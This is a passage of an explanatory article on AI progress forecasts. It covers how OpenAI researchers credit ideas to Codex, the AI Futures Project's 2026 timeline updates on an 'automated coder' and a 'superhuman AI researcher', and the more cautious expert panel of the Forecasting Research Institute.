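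OpenAI's researchers still make most of the decisions. Infobae reports that those who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Others complained that agents lack research taste. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI in coming up with ideas for much longer.

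Both companies have a reason to report high figures, because they sell the agents and need investors to believe in them. They also have a reason to report human oversight, because they want governments to believe that people remain in charge. OpenAI published failures as well as successes, which makes its figures more credible than a single headline percentage would be.

Even perfectly accurate measures would cover only customers who are easy to serve. When an agent at OpenAI writes a tool for researchers, the users are software experts who tell it directly, in technical terms, what they want and quickly notice when something is wrong. An agent building a system for a hospital would have none of these advantages.

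### The AI Futures Project and the expert panel

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, regularly updates its forecasts. Its milestone for software is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

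Part of the change came from new data, which led them to shorten their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Another part came from Kokotajlo's judgment of what an automated coder would need. After seeing Opus 4.6, he lowered the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

By August the forecasters were less satisfied with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the forecasters estimate how long that gain takes to double. This approach doesn't rely on tidy tasks, but it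 again requires measuring productivity, which is difficult. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

The forecasts shifted much more in the November update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

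They changed their minds mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, whose best evidence they presumably couldn't see either. They also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting.

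The group's record so far is respectable. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. They graded their own predictions, though they did report the shortfall. At 65% of the predicted pace, progress forecast to take two years would take about three, which makes little difference to a ten-year question.

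The definitions make more difference. An automated coder only has to be worth more to a company than its engineers working without AI. The company might still do better with both, and it would keep its researchers and managers, who could tell the agents what to build. OpenAI asked its researchers in a survey what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which is a large share but suggests that most would not give up the whole team.

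The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts is far more cautious. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on earlier questions, said 2047. Together, the experts' medians imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast.

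However, the institute's standard requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could match expert software engineers and still fail because it was mediocre at film editing or diplomacy. Expert-level software work for outside clients is a harder milestone than the automated coder and an easier one than the panel's, so neither mid-2028 nor the panel's 2050 can be used as a date for it.
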